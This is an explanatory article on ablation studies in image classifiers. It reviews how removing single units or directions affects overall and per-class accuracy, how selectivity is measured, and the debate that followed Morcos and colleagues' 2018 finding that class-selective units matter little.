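# Ablating single units and single directions in image classifiers

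## What it means to ablate a unit or a direction

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes one part of a trained neural network and measures how much worse the network then performs. In image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, the part is often a single unit, the artificial counterpart of a neuron. Some units respond strongly to pictures of one class and barely at all to anything else; Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, call them "cat neurons". Ablation can test whether a classifier depends on its cat neuron to recognize cats. In the best-known study of such units, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found them no more important to overall performance than other units. Much of the later work examines what that finding implies.

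### The parts of an image classifier

Many of these studies use AlexNet, a network from 2012, so it is the example here. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its layout. The first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of learned numbers (weights) covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network moves each filter across the picture in steps of four pixels. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The ReLU then turns any negative result into zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, which is high where the picture matches the filter's pattern and zero where it doesn't. One filter's activations at all positions form a feature map.

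Each later convolutional layer does the same to the maps of the layer before. The fifth layer has 256 feature maps, and the patterns they detect have shifted from edges and colors toward things like dog faces. Fully connected layers follow, where each unit outputs one number for the whole image instead of a map. The last layer has one unit per class, which outputs that class's score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

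Training adjusts the network's weights using a set of labeled pictures. Training accuracy is the share of those pictures that the network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for pictures held back from training. A network that has only memorized its labels can reach nearly 100 percent training accuracy and do no better than chance on the test pictures, so it matters which set a study uses to measure the damage from ablation.

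### Units, directions and ablation

A *unit* here means one neuron in a fully connected layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer, following Morcos and colleagues. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a single weight a "neuron". Zeroing one weight removes one connection, while ablating a unit in AlexNet's first layer removes the effect of all 363 weights in its filter (11 × 11 pixels × 3 colors).

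A *direction* is more general. Write the activations of a layer's units as a list of numbers, a vector *a*. A direction is then either the activation of one unit or a weighted combination of several. If *v* is a vector of length 1 holding the combination's weights, the layer's activity along it is the dot product *a · v*, and setting that activity to zero gives

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

If two units have activations 3 and 1, and *v* weights them equally, removing this direction leaves 1 and −1. This preserves the difference between the units but makes their sum zero. ReLU units never produce negative values such as −1, which is a possible difficulty with ablation. When *v* puts all its weight on one unit, the formula just sets that unit to zero.

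*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with a value that does not depend on the input image. The value may be zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another randomly chosen image (resample ablation). The weights elsewhere stay unchanged, and the later layers compute with the altered activation.

### Which value to put in

Morcos and colleagues clamped units to zero. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, instead set the unit's own weights and bias to zero. In a plain layer this has the same effect, since a sum of products with zero weights is zero and the ReLU leaves zero unchanged. The two operations can differ in a network with batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each feature map using averages stored from training. A map that enters that step as all zeros may leave it as a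 nonzero constant, which still carries no information about the image.

In an appendix, Morcos and colleagues report that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. One might expect the mean to disturb the later layers least, since it's a fair guess at what the unit would have put out anyway. They compared the two by removing more and more feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed the mean separately for every position in the map, so the replacement was a fixed pattern of average activity. They used zero in all their other ablations.

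They warn that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes could badly hurt performance whatever the unit contributes, but they don't establish why the mean did worse. A likely reason is that, with a ReLU, many units output exactly zero on most pictures and fire strongly on a few. One AlexNet unit that Gale and colleagues examined gave exactly 0 on about 597,000 of some 720,000 pictures. Later layers receive zero from a unit like this whenever its pattern is absent, while the mean is a weak signal that the unit may almost never give. When many maps are fixed at their means, the next layer receives a combination of values that probably no photograph would produce.

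Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can look like evidence of a different input or conflict with the information in other components. Only deletion reflects how important the component was. To keep spoofing low, they search for the replacement constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, using a task in which it completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero and 33 percent as much as the mean, so most of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing.

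Those figures also suggest that replacing with the mean usually did less damage than replacing with zero, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual explanation. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, all components write to one shared channel, so zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones outside their normal range. Zeros and means did equal damage when Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, removed half of the attention units from a transformer that classifies images. Accuracy fell from 80.3 percent to 48.7 percent with either replacement. The activations of most attention units in the models they studied are spread roughly evenly around zero, so their means are close to zero. Replacing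 activations with ones taken from pictures of random pixels did more damage, lowering accuracy to 39.3 percent.

Whether zero or the mean disrupts the network less therefore depends on the network, so it is risky to compare a drop measured with zeros in one study with a drop measured with means in another. A simple remedy is to run both. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed sets of components in five language models, repeated the work with means, and reached the same conclusions.

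Even with a well-chosen value, a small loss of accuracy is ambiguous. The unit may have done nothing useful, or the loss may be small because of redundancy or self-repair. *Redundancy* means that several components carry the same information in the intact network, so removing one has little effect. *Self-repair* means that later components change their output after an ablation and partly restore the result. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need more than the accuracy figure. They have to measure what the later components do after the removal, as some have done in transformers.

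### Scoring how selective a unit is

To ask whether selective units matter more, one needs a number for selectivity. Morcos and colleagues adapted one from neuroscience, the *class selectivity index*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_{\max} - m_{\text{rest}}}{m_{\max} + m_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here m_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its mean activation across the other classes. For a feature map, they first average the activations over all positions. Because ReLU activations are never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). A unit with a mean of 9 for dogs and 1 for every other class scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8.

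Now suppose there are ten classes, and a unit has a mean of 4 for five of them and 0 for the other five. Its m_max is 4, and the remaining nine classes include four at 4 and five at 0, so m_rest is 16/9, about 1.78, and the index is about 0.38. That is a mediocre score, but if the unit's activation hardly varies within a class, it separates the two groups of five perfectly, which is very useful to a later layer.

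That kind of unit scores better on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class, usually in bits. With ten equally common classes, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The half-and-half unit cuts the candidates from ten to five, which supplies 1 bit. The dog unit supplies only 0.47 bits, even if it always gives 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else, because nine times out of ten it only rules out dogs. This reverses the ranking of the two units. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would score low on their index, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information.

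The index also misses units that are inactive for only one class. A unit with a mean activation of 4 for nine classes and 0 for the tenth scores 0.06, although its inactivity identifies the tenth class as reliably as the dog unit's activity identifies dogs. Some newer work avoids this problem. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which studies a vision transformer, scores each unit by how well its activation separates a class from all other images, whether the activation is higher or lower for that class. Scores range from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.

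The opposite complaint is that the index overstates how selective a unit is. Gale and colleagues computed it for 2,239 units in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, and 1,487 of them scored above 0.9. They also examined a unit in the previous layer (the one that gave 0 on most pictures). It scores 0.92 for Monarch butterflies, which means that its average output for butterflies is 24 times its average for everything else. But it gave 0 on 72 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures, and with the threshold set to best separate butterflies from the rest, more than 99 percent of the pictures above the threshold showed something else.

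That last figure sounds worse than it is, because butterflies make up only about one picture in 580. A detector that caught every butterfly and misfired on 1 percent of the other pictures would be wrong about 85 percent of the time it fired. The unit still falls well short of that standard. A high index is evidence about averages and doesn't show that a unit detects a class reliably.

### Selective units before 2018

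Interest in selective units came partly from neuroscience, where researchers have long recorded from single cells. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to simple stimuli, while cells further along the visual pathway respond to complex ones. Morcos and Barrett mention the "Jennifer Aniston neurons". Neuroscientists also study the effects of damage to part of the brain, and Morcos and Barrett present their deletions as the same method, applied more precisely than is possible in living tissue.

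An influential study of artificial networks, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), examined a network trained on 2.4 million pictures to name 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, with no labels for the objects in them. The researchers showed online workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most and asked what the regions had in common. Many units in the later layers responded to particular objects. In a separate test, the researchers stripped bedroom pictures down to the least that the network still classed as a bedroom. The bed remained in 87 percent of them, which showed that objects mattered to the classifier. But because this test changed the input and left the network intact, it doesn't show that the network needs its bed unit to recognize bedrooms.

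*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labeling. It marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared them with human outlines of more than a thousand visual concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4 percent of the combined area. Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them, and found 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it exactly. So single units match more human concepts than random mixtures of them do. Bau and colleagues also concluded that interpretability and the ability to tell classes apart are separate properties.

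Researchers who prune networks had been removing units for years to make networks smaller while keeping performance about the same. They commonly chose what to cut by the size of the weights, for instance the sum of the absolute weights in a filter. For individual weights, at least, size is a weak guide to how much removing them reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude and by the accuracy lost on removing each one, and the top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25 percent of their members, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Pruning research had thus shown that networks can lose many units with little drop in performance, and the labeling studies had shown that some units respond to things people can name. According to Morcos and colleagues, nobody had yet checked whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much the network's performance drops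 without it.

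## Removing one unit and measuring overall performance

To compare a unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it, Morcos and colleagues computed the class selectivity index of each unit in three networks, then set that unit alone to zero and measured how much worse the network did on test pictures. The smallest network classified handwritten digits from MNIST and had two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of 128 units each. The second, an 11-layer convolutional network, classified CIFAR-10 pictures and had 64 feature maps in its first layer and 512 in its last. The largest, a 50-layer residual network (ResNet), sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its own input.

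The researchers measured the damage from removing a unit as the rise in test loss. Training reduces loss, which for a classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class, averaged over the pictures. Suppose that removing a unit lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6 for a picture of a cat. The network still classifies the picture correctly, so its accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that picture rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Removing one unit among hundreds or thousands rarely changes many classifications, so loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy here.

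### Selectivity against damage

To relate the two quantities, Morcos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the numbers and compares only their order. Rank the units from least to most selective, rank them again from least to most damaging, and let *d* be the difference between a unit's two ranks. For *n* units without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

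The result, ρ, is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, suppose five units, listed from least to most selective, have damage ranks of 5, 1, 4, 3 and 2, where 1 is the least damage. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 28, so ρ is −0.4. Removing the more selective units tends to do less damage here, but there are exceptions, since the unit whose removal does the least damage is the second least selective.

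On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was close to zero (0.095), and the network could lose many of its highly selective units with minimal effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective maps hurt the ResNet no more than removing unselective ones.

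The CIFAR-10 correlation of −0.428 pools all the layers. Selectivity rose with depth in both convolutional networks, and removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. Those two trends would produce a negative correlation in the pooled data even if selectivity made no difference within any single layer, so Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative relationship, and later layers showed none. The pooled figure therefore describes the later layers poorly, and those are where people usually look for cat neurons.

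Another limit is that both convolutional networks used batch normalization. Morcos and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that networks trained with it have much less selective feature maps than networks trained without it. The comparison in the convolutional networks may therefore have included few of the very selective units that the debate is about, though the MNIST network had plenty of them.

Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit caused, although there was some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

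A group of neuroscientists at Osaka University ran nearly the same experiment on two networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, removed units one at a time from the first two fully connected layers, known as fc6 and fc7, each of which has 4,096 units. The typical removal raised the loss by well under a tenth of a percent. Their correlations were all negative:

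| Network and data | Units removed | Rank correlation of selectivity with damage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network, MNIST | Hidden layers | 0.095 | Morcos and colleagues |
| 11-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Feature maps, layers pooled | −0.428 | Morcos and colleagues |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | fc6 | −0.43 | Kanda and colleagues |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | fc7 | −0.09 | Kanda and colleagues |
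| VGG-19, ImageNet | fc6 | −0.32 | Kanda and colleagues |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | fc7 | −0.10 | Kanda and colleagues |

The fc6 values appear to conflict with the results of Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship in later layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training may be responsible. The later layers Kanda and colleagues tested were fully connected, while those in the CIFAR-10 network were convolutional. They found a similar negative correlation in almost all the convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. The last convolutional layer of each network was an exception, which is closer to the earlier result.

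The size of the effects is hard to interpret because the experiment used only the five pictures in each class that the intact network handled best, 5,000 in all. The loss on such pictures is very low to begin with, and because the selection favored the intact network, almost any change to it is likely to look like damage. It is harder to see why the selection would make unselective units look more important than selective ones. In any case, none of the six correlations supports the intuition that a highly selective unit is especially important.

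### The size of the weights

If selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, one candidate for a better guide is a filter's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This measure was already common in pruning. A filter with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 has an L1 norm of 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues used the L1 norm to test indirectly whether selectivity predicts damage. Earlier pruning work had found that a filter's norm predicts the damage from removing it, so they reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage, it should correlate with the norm. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network, and in the CIFAR-10 network filters with larger norms tended to be less selective. But two good predictors of the same thing need not correlate with each other. If damage were the sum of two unrelated properties with equal spread, each property would have a correlation of 0.71 with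 damage and none with the other. The argument therefore depends mainly on the direct comparison of selectivity with measured damage, and the L1 comparison adds little.

Zhou and colleagues compared the norm with measured damage. They used an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes, and removed units one at a time from three of its convolutional layers. No removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 percentage point. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, a difference of about 146 of the 73,000 test pictures. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues that a network can lose any one unit with little effect on overall accuracy. But with 365 equally common classes, a network that stopped recognizing one class altogether would lose at most 0.27 points. A small overall drop can therefore include severe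 damage to individual classes, which Zhou and colleagues also found.

They then checked which properties of a unit went with a larger overall drop. Again, the more selective the unit, the less overall accuracy fell. Accuracy also fell less for units whose activation more closely followed the predicted probability of a class or better matched a labeled visual concept. Only a larger L1 norm of the unit's weights went with a larger drop.

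One plausible reason is that a unit with large weights tends to produce large activations, so removing it changes the next layer's input more. The selectivity index doesn't reflect the size of the activations because it is a ratio. The dog unit with means of 9 and 1 has the same score as a unit with means of 0.09 and 0.01, although the second barely affects the next layer unless that layer gives it very large weights.

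Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) offer evidence for this explanation in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their average activity, then zeroed one group at a time. In AlexNet and three other convolutional networks, zeroing the most selective and most active group damaged recognition of that class the most. Zeroing selective but less active groups did much less damage, so a comparison based on selectivity alone averages strong effects with weak ones. That could account for the weak relationship in the earlier studies. But because Hayne and colleagues removed groups of units and measured damage to one class at a time, their result doesn't show that a score combining selectivity and activity would predict the overall damage from losing a single unit.

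In a network with batch normalization, a filter with a large L1 norm does not necessarily produce large activations. Doubling all the filter's weights has practically no effect, because the normalization step divides the change in scale back out. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues used for this comparison had no batch normalization, so their finding may not carry over to the many networks that use it.

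### Poor predictor, unnecessary or harmful

People have drawn three conclusions from the 2018 experiments, some much better supported than others: that class selectivity predicts importance poorly, that selective units are unnecessary, and that they may be harmful.

The experiments directly support the claim that selectivity predicts importance poorly, as long as "importance" means the effect of removing one unit on overall performance. "Poorly" is slightly misleading for some layers, where a correlation of around −0.4 means that selectivity gives some information about damage. Removing more selective units in those layers tends to cause less damage, the opposite of what most people expected.

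Morcos and colleagues cautiously write that individually selective units "may not be necessary for strong network performance". Removing single units can't establish whether this is true, because each removal leaves every other selective unit in place. If several of them are redundant, each will look dispensable even though removing them all would harm the network's performance. Finding that selective units matter no more than others also doesn't show that they don't matter. Removing most unselective units one at a time has little effect too, but that doesn't mean the network could manage without all its unselective units.

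Selective units would be harmful if a network did better without them. A negative correlation shows only that removing selective units does less damage than removing others, and every removal could still make the network worse. Morcos and colleagues wrote that selectivity "may actually be detrimental" and called for further work on whether it helps or hurts. Their other reason for raising this possibility was that batch normalization generally improves networks and lowers selectivity, but it also changes much else about training. A proper test requires training networks to be more or less selective, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did in *Selectivity considered harmful*.

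Kanda and colleagues come closest to showing directly, by removing single units, that selective units can harm a network. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, 597 of the 4,096 units were more selective than the median and lowered the overall loss when removed. The improvements were tiny. In their example, removing a highly selective unit reduced the loss by 0.051 percent, while removing a less selective one raised it by 0.293 percent. They also found that selective units helped with their own classes and slightly hurt the rest. When they removed many units at once, the network did best if the remaining units included both selective and unselective ones, which would be hard to explain if selective units were simply harmful.

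Following the more dramatic reading, Morcos and colleagues warned that methods which explain a network through its most selective units, or through the images that excite a unit most, may be misleading. Zhou and colleagues took this as a challenge to years of work on visualizing units, including their own, and argued that the two bodies of results are compatible. Writing for a general audience, Morcos and Barrett left out the suggestion of harm but also most of the qualifications. They told readers that cat neurons are no more important than "confusing neurons" whose activity has no obvious pattern. This accurately summarizes the overall-loss experiments, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a cat neuron is not especially important for recognizing cats, which these experiments did not test.

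### Selectivity for things other than classes

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features, such as an edge, a texture or a wheel. They thought their results might extend to features in general, because a class is in a sense a very abstract feature, but they left the question open.

Jumpei Ukita studied orientation-selective units in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition* (2018). These units respond to bars or edges at one angle and much less to others, as many cells in the visual cortex do. Ukita found that removing strongly orientation-selective units harmed the network more than removing less selective ones.

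The finding doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because one unit can be highly selective for orientation and hardly selective for class. Vertical edges appear in pictures of doors, trees, trucks and giraffes. A unit that detects them will have a similar mean activation for many classes, and so a low class selectivity index, but removing it may lower accuracy on all those classes. This might explain why the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, where edge detectors are common and the units with low class selectivity may be the ones that help to identify every class. Morcos and colleagues didn't measure orientation selectivity, so their data can't confirm this. But "selective units are unimportant" is too broad a summary, because a unit's importance depends on what it is selective for.

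In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) found a mismatch between selectivity and usefulness in a network that processes radar images of the Earth's surface. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that arises when echoes from many small scatterers interfere. The network, SARMAE, is a masked autoencoder rather than a classifier: it receives part of an image and has to reconstruct the rest. In these experiments it received 49 of 196 patches, and Singh and Krishna scored it by the correlation between the hidden pixels it filled in and the true ones.

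They also tested restoring a unit's activation instead of removing it. They ran the network on a clean and a speckled version of the same scene and copied the unit's clean activation into the speckled run. If the unit's disturbed activity contributed to the worse reconstruction, the reconstruction should improve. They measured the improvement as the share of the lost correlation that the copying recovered.

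Singh and Krishna's survey had identified 36 units that reliably responded more to speckle than to similar patterns. Restoring all 36 made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5 percent of the loss. Restoring 64 other units recovered 44.1 percent. Singh and Krishna had chosen those 64 from the first of the encoder's 12 fully connected layers by estimating how much each unit's change would affect the reconstruction, and then tested them on new scenes. When they restored the 64 but kept the 36 at their noisy values, 96.5 percent of the gain remained, so the benefit hardly depended on the speckle-selective units returning to normal.

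Most of the 36 selective units were in later layers than the 64, so the layer could explain part of the difference. The selection method also mattered in a follow-up that used only deeper layers and equal numbers of units. Units chosen by estimated effect recovered 18.8 percent, compared with −3.1 percent for those chosen by selectivity.

This is suggestive support for the 2018 result at best. Speckle is a nuisance, and a unit that detects it need not carry any information that the reconstruction requires. A cat neuron responds to something the classifier has to report, so it is much more likely in advance to be useful. Copying in a clean value also differs from ablation, because it tests whether correcting the unit is enough to help, not whether the network needs it. Singh and Krishna did ablate the 64 useful units, replacing each one's value with its mean on clean images. This lowered the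 correlation by 0.042, while ablating comparable control sets lowered it by at most 0.0018.

When Singh and Krishna trained a simple land-cover classifier on SARMAE's internal activations, restoring the 64 units did not clearly improve results on speckled images, and neither did restoring the selective units. Only restoring the whole first layer clearly helped. This suggests that, even within one network, classifying a scene may depend on different units than reconstructing it.

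## Removing one unit and measuring each class separately

Zhou and colleagues responded to the 2018 finding by running nearly the same experiment but measuring accuracy separately for each class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on ImageNet and on Places. Then they removed one unit at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on held-out pictures. The *overall accuracy drop* covers all the pictures, while a *class accuracy drop* covers only the pictures of one class, so each unit has 365 class accuracy drops on Places and 1,000 on ImageNet. They summarized each unit by its largest class accuracy drop, which they call the *max class accuracy drop*.

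The bed unit is in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on Places. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which tend to carry lettering. In general, accuracy fell most on classes that matched what the unit appeared to detect. For more than half of the conv5 units in the Places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop in that layer was 50 points.

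### How a large loss disappears in the average

When every class has the same number of test pictures, the overall drop is the mean of the class drops. With *C* classes,

$$\text{overall drop} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\text{drop}_c$$

The 23-point loss on youth hostels, one of 365 classes, lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Adding the 15-point loss on bedrooms brings this to 0.10. By comparison, removing a hypothetical unit that detects a common kind of edge might lower accuracy by half a point in every class. Overall accuracy would then fall by 0.5 points, about eight times as much as from the youth hostel loss, though the damage to any one class would be hard to notice. Ranking units by overall accuracy would therefore put the edge unit above the bed unit, even though removing the bed unit does far more damage to its worst-hit class.

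The two sets of results can both be true because removing a selective unit tends to damage only a few classes, and Morcos and colleagues averaged the test loss over all pictures, which dilutes that damage. Zhou and colleagues object only to the warning that studying selective units may be misleading, since a network without its bed unit is much worse at recognizing bedrooms.

The averaging argument is weaker for networks with few classes. A loss of 23 points in one of ten classes lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to see. The two correlations that Morcos and colleagues quantified, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, both come from ten-class networks. Averaging still dilutes the effect in these networks, since a unit that serves one class in ten can do at most a tenth of the damage of a unit that all ten depend on. But Zhou and colleagues did not test any ten-class networks, so their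 reply applies most directly to the ImageNet result.

### Which units do the most damage to some class

Zhou and colleagues next looked for unit properties associated with a large class drop in the AlexNet trained on Places. They examined class selectivity, the L1 norm of the unit's weights, *class correlation*, and *concept alignment*. Class correlation is the ordinary correlation across pictures between the unit's activation and the probability the network gives to a class. Concept alignment is the unit's overlap with human outlines of a visual concept, as in *Network Dissection*. For every property except the L1 norm, they used the unit's highest value over all classes or concepts.

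| As this property rises | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Less | More, strongly |
| Class correlation | Less | More, strongly |
| Concept alignment | Less | More, less strongly |
| L1 norm | More | More |

The original plots show a drop in accuracy as a negative number, so a loss of 23 points appears as −23. Anyone who thinks of a drop as a positive amount will read the correlations backwards. The paper reports a "clear negative correlation" between selectivity and the max class accuracy drop, which means that removing more selective units does more damage to some class. The positive correlation between selectivity and the overall drop means that removing more selective units does less damage overall.

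Of the four, only weight size goes with more damage on both measures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be why pruning by L1 norm works. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* reports newer evidence on the size of single weights. When the researchers removed the tenth of the weights with the largest absolute values from a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes, and 20 further passes through the training data did not restore it. After they removed any other tenth, retraining restored the accuracy. Most of the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent. These results support the link between L1 norm and overall accuracy, but the researchers removed many weights at once and did not test the damage to single classes.

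The correlations with selectivity pair a unit's highest selectivity with the largest drop in accuracy for any class when the unit is removed, but these may belong to different classes. A unit could be selective for bedrooms and still count in favor of the relationship if removing it reduced accuracy most for hospital rooms. *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that the class whose accuracy falls is not always the one the unit is selective for.

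Another experiment in the same paper partly closes this gap. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. For each conv5 unit, they recorded which class lost the most accuracy when they removed the unit. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity scores for every class. They trained it on units from three of the networks and tested it on units from the other two, where it predicted the right class for 38.08 percent of units. Using class correlations instead gave 38.28 percent, using concept alignments gave 38.67 percent, and averaging the three predictions gave 39.06 percent.

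Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 percent of the time, so a unit's activity carries a lot of information about which class its removal will damage most. Always guessing the most often damaged class would be a stricter baseline, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy. The prediction accuracy could also understate how predictable the damage is. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 10 points and on another by 9, which class is damaged most may depend on a couple of pictures.

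Two AlexNets have 512 conv5 units in total, so the percentages for concept alignment, class correlation and class selectivity correspond to 198, 196 and 195 correct answers. Zhou and colleagues say that concept alignment did better than the other two properties, but a difference of at most three units is no reason to prefer one property over another.

### Whether chance could produce the largest drops

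Picking the class with the largest accuracy drop out of several hundred tends to overstate a unit's effect. Even if removing the unit harmed no class in particular, one class would drop the most by chance, and that drop can be larger when there are fewer pictures per class. Zhou and colleagues had 200 validation pictures per class for Places and 50 for ImageNet, where a single picture changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports only 100 validation pictures per class for Places.

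Suppose that removing a unit changes the classifier's answer from right to wrong on 2 percent of the pictures and from wrong to right on another 2 percent, regardless of class. With 200 pictures per class, a typical class would gain or lose roughly 1.4 percentage points of accuracy by chance, and the largest loss among 365 classes would be roughly 4 points. With 100 pictures per class, the largest loss would be roughly 6 points. On ImageNet, with 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes, it would be roughly 10.

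Chance variation of this kind is far too small to explain drops of 23 or 50 points, so the bed and waterfall results hold. It is less certain that more than half the units, removed one at a time, each lower some class's accuracy by over 10 points. With 100 pictures per class, about 5 percent of pictures would have to switch from right to wrong, and another 5 percent from wrong to right, for chance alone to lower the worst-affected Places class by 9 or 10 points. Most of the drops over 10 points are probably real, but we can't say how many without knowing how many predictions each removal changed.

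The random baselines in the paper only partly address this. Zhou and colleagues gave each unit a random number and correlated those numbers with the drops, which tests the correlations but not the size of the drops. When they removed units in random order, class accuracy hardly changed, but they averaged over classes instead of taking the worst one. Their comparison with random mixtures of units is a closer match because it takes the worst of the same classes over the same pictures. Removing single units produced larger drops than removing mixtures. However, removing mixtures also did less damage overall, so it may have changed fewer predictions, which would make the worst drop smaller by chance alone.

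The prediction test is better evidence against chance. If chance decided which class came out worst, a unit's selectivity scores would do little to help predict that class, especially in networks the classifier was not trained on. The scores would still help somewhat if certain classes contain many borderline pictures and so often come out worst whichever unit is removed. This is another reason a comparison with the most common answer, which is missing, would have been useful.

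A more direct remedy is to choose units using one set of pictures and measure the effect of removing them on another, since a chance loss won't repeat itself. Bau and colleagues did this with VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on Places. They used training pictures to rank the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class. The top four units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. On held-out pictures, the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy, and removing all four units lowered this to 64.0 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent.

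They also counted the classes for which each unit ranked among the four most important. The units that matched human concepts best were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none matched concepts less well. That may explain why concept alignment was less strongly associated with damage to the worst-hit class in AlexNet. Snow, for example, helps to identify ski slopes, glaciers and igloos, so a good snow detector's contribution is spread across several classes.

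Any such measure can be checked by also computing it for randomly chosen units. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped a network's units by the strength of their connections or by how closely their activations rise and fall together, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Their groups were reliably more consistent than the random ones in the visual features they responded to, but not in their link to particular classes. A link to particular classes may therefore look less impressive beside the right comparison, though this result doesn't count against Zhou and colleagues, because Hod and colleagues did not pick units for their selectivity.

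### Gains in other classes

*Selectivity considered harmful* summarizes the reply as showing that removing a selective unit impairs some classes, but that a "compensatory increase" in others can often leave overall accuracy unaffected. Zhou and colleagues, however, report only slight benefits for a few classes, which they don't show in detail because the classes have no evident connection with the unit. They attribute the small overall drop to averaging across classes.

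The numbers for the bed unit support them. Because both overall figures are rounded to a tenth of a point, the true overall drop is between 0.1 and 0.3 points, or between 37 and 110 points summed over 365 classes. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points. So the other 363 classes together gained at most two or three points, and more likely lost some.

The word "compensatory" suits the results of Kanda and colleagues better. They selected selective units whose removal lowered the overall loss, 597 in AlexNet and 621 in VGG-19. Removing one typically raised the loss on the unit's own category and lowered it on the others. The selection guarantees most of this pattern, because if the loss rises on one category and the overall loss still falls, the loss on the others must have fallen. The results therefore don't show that selective units in general behave like this.

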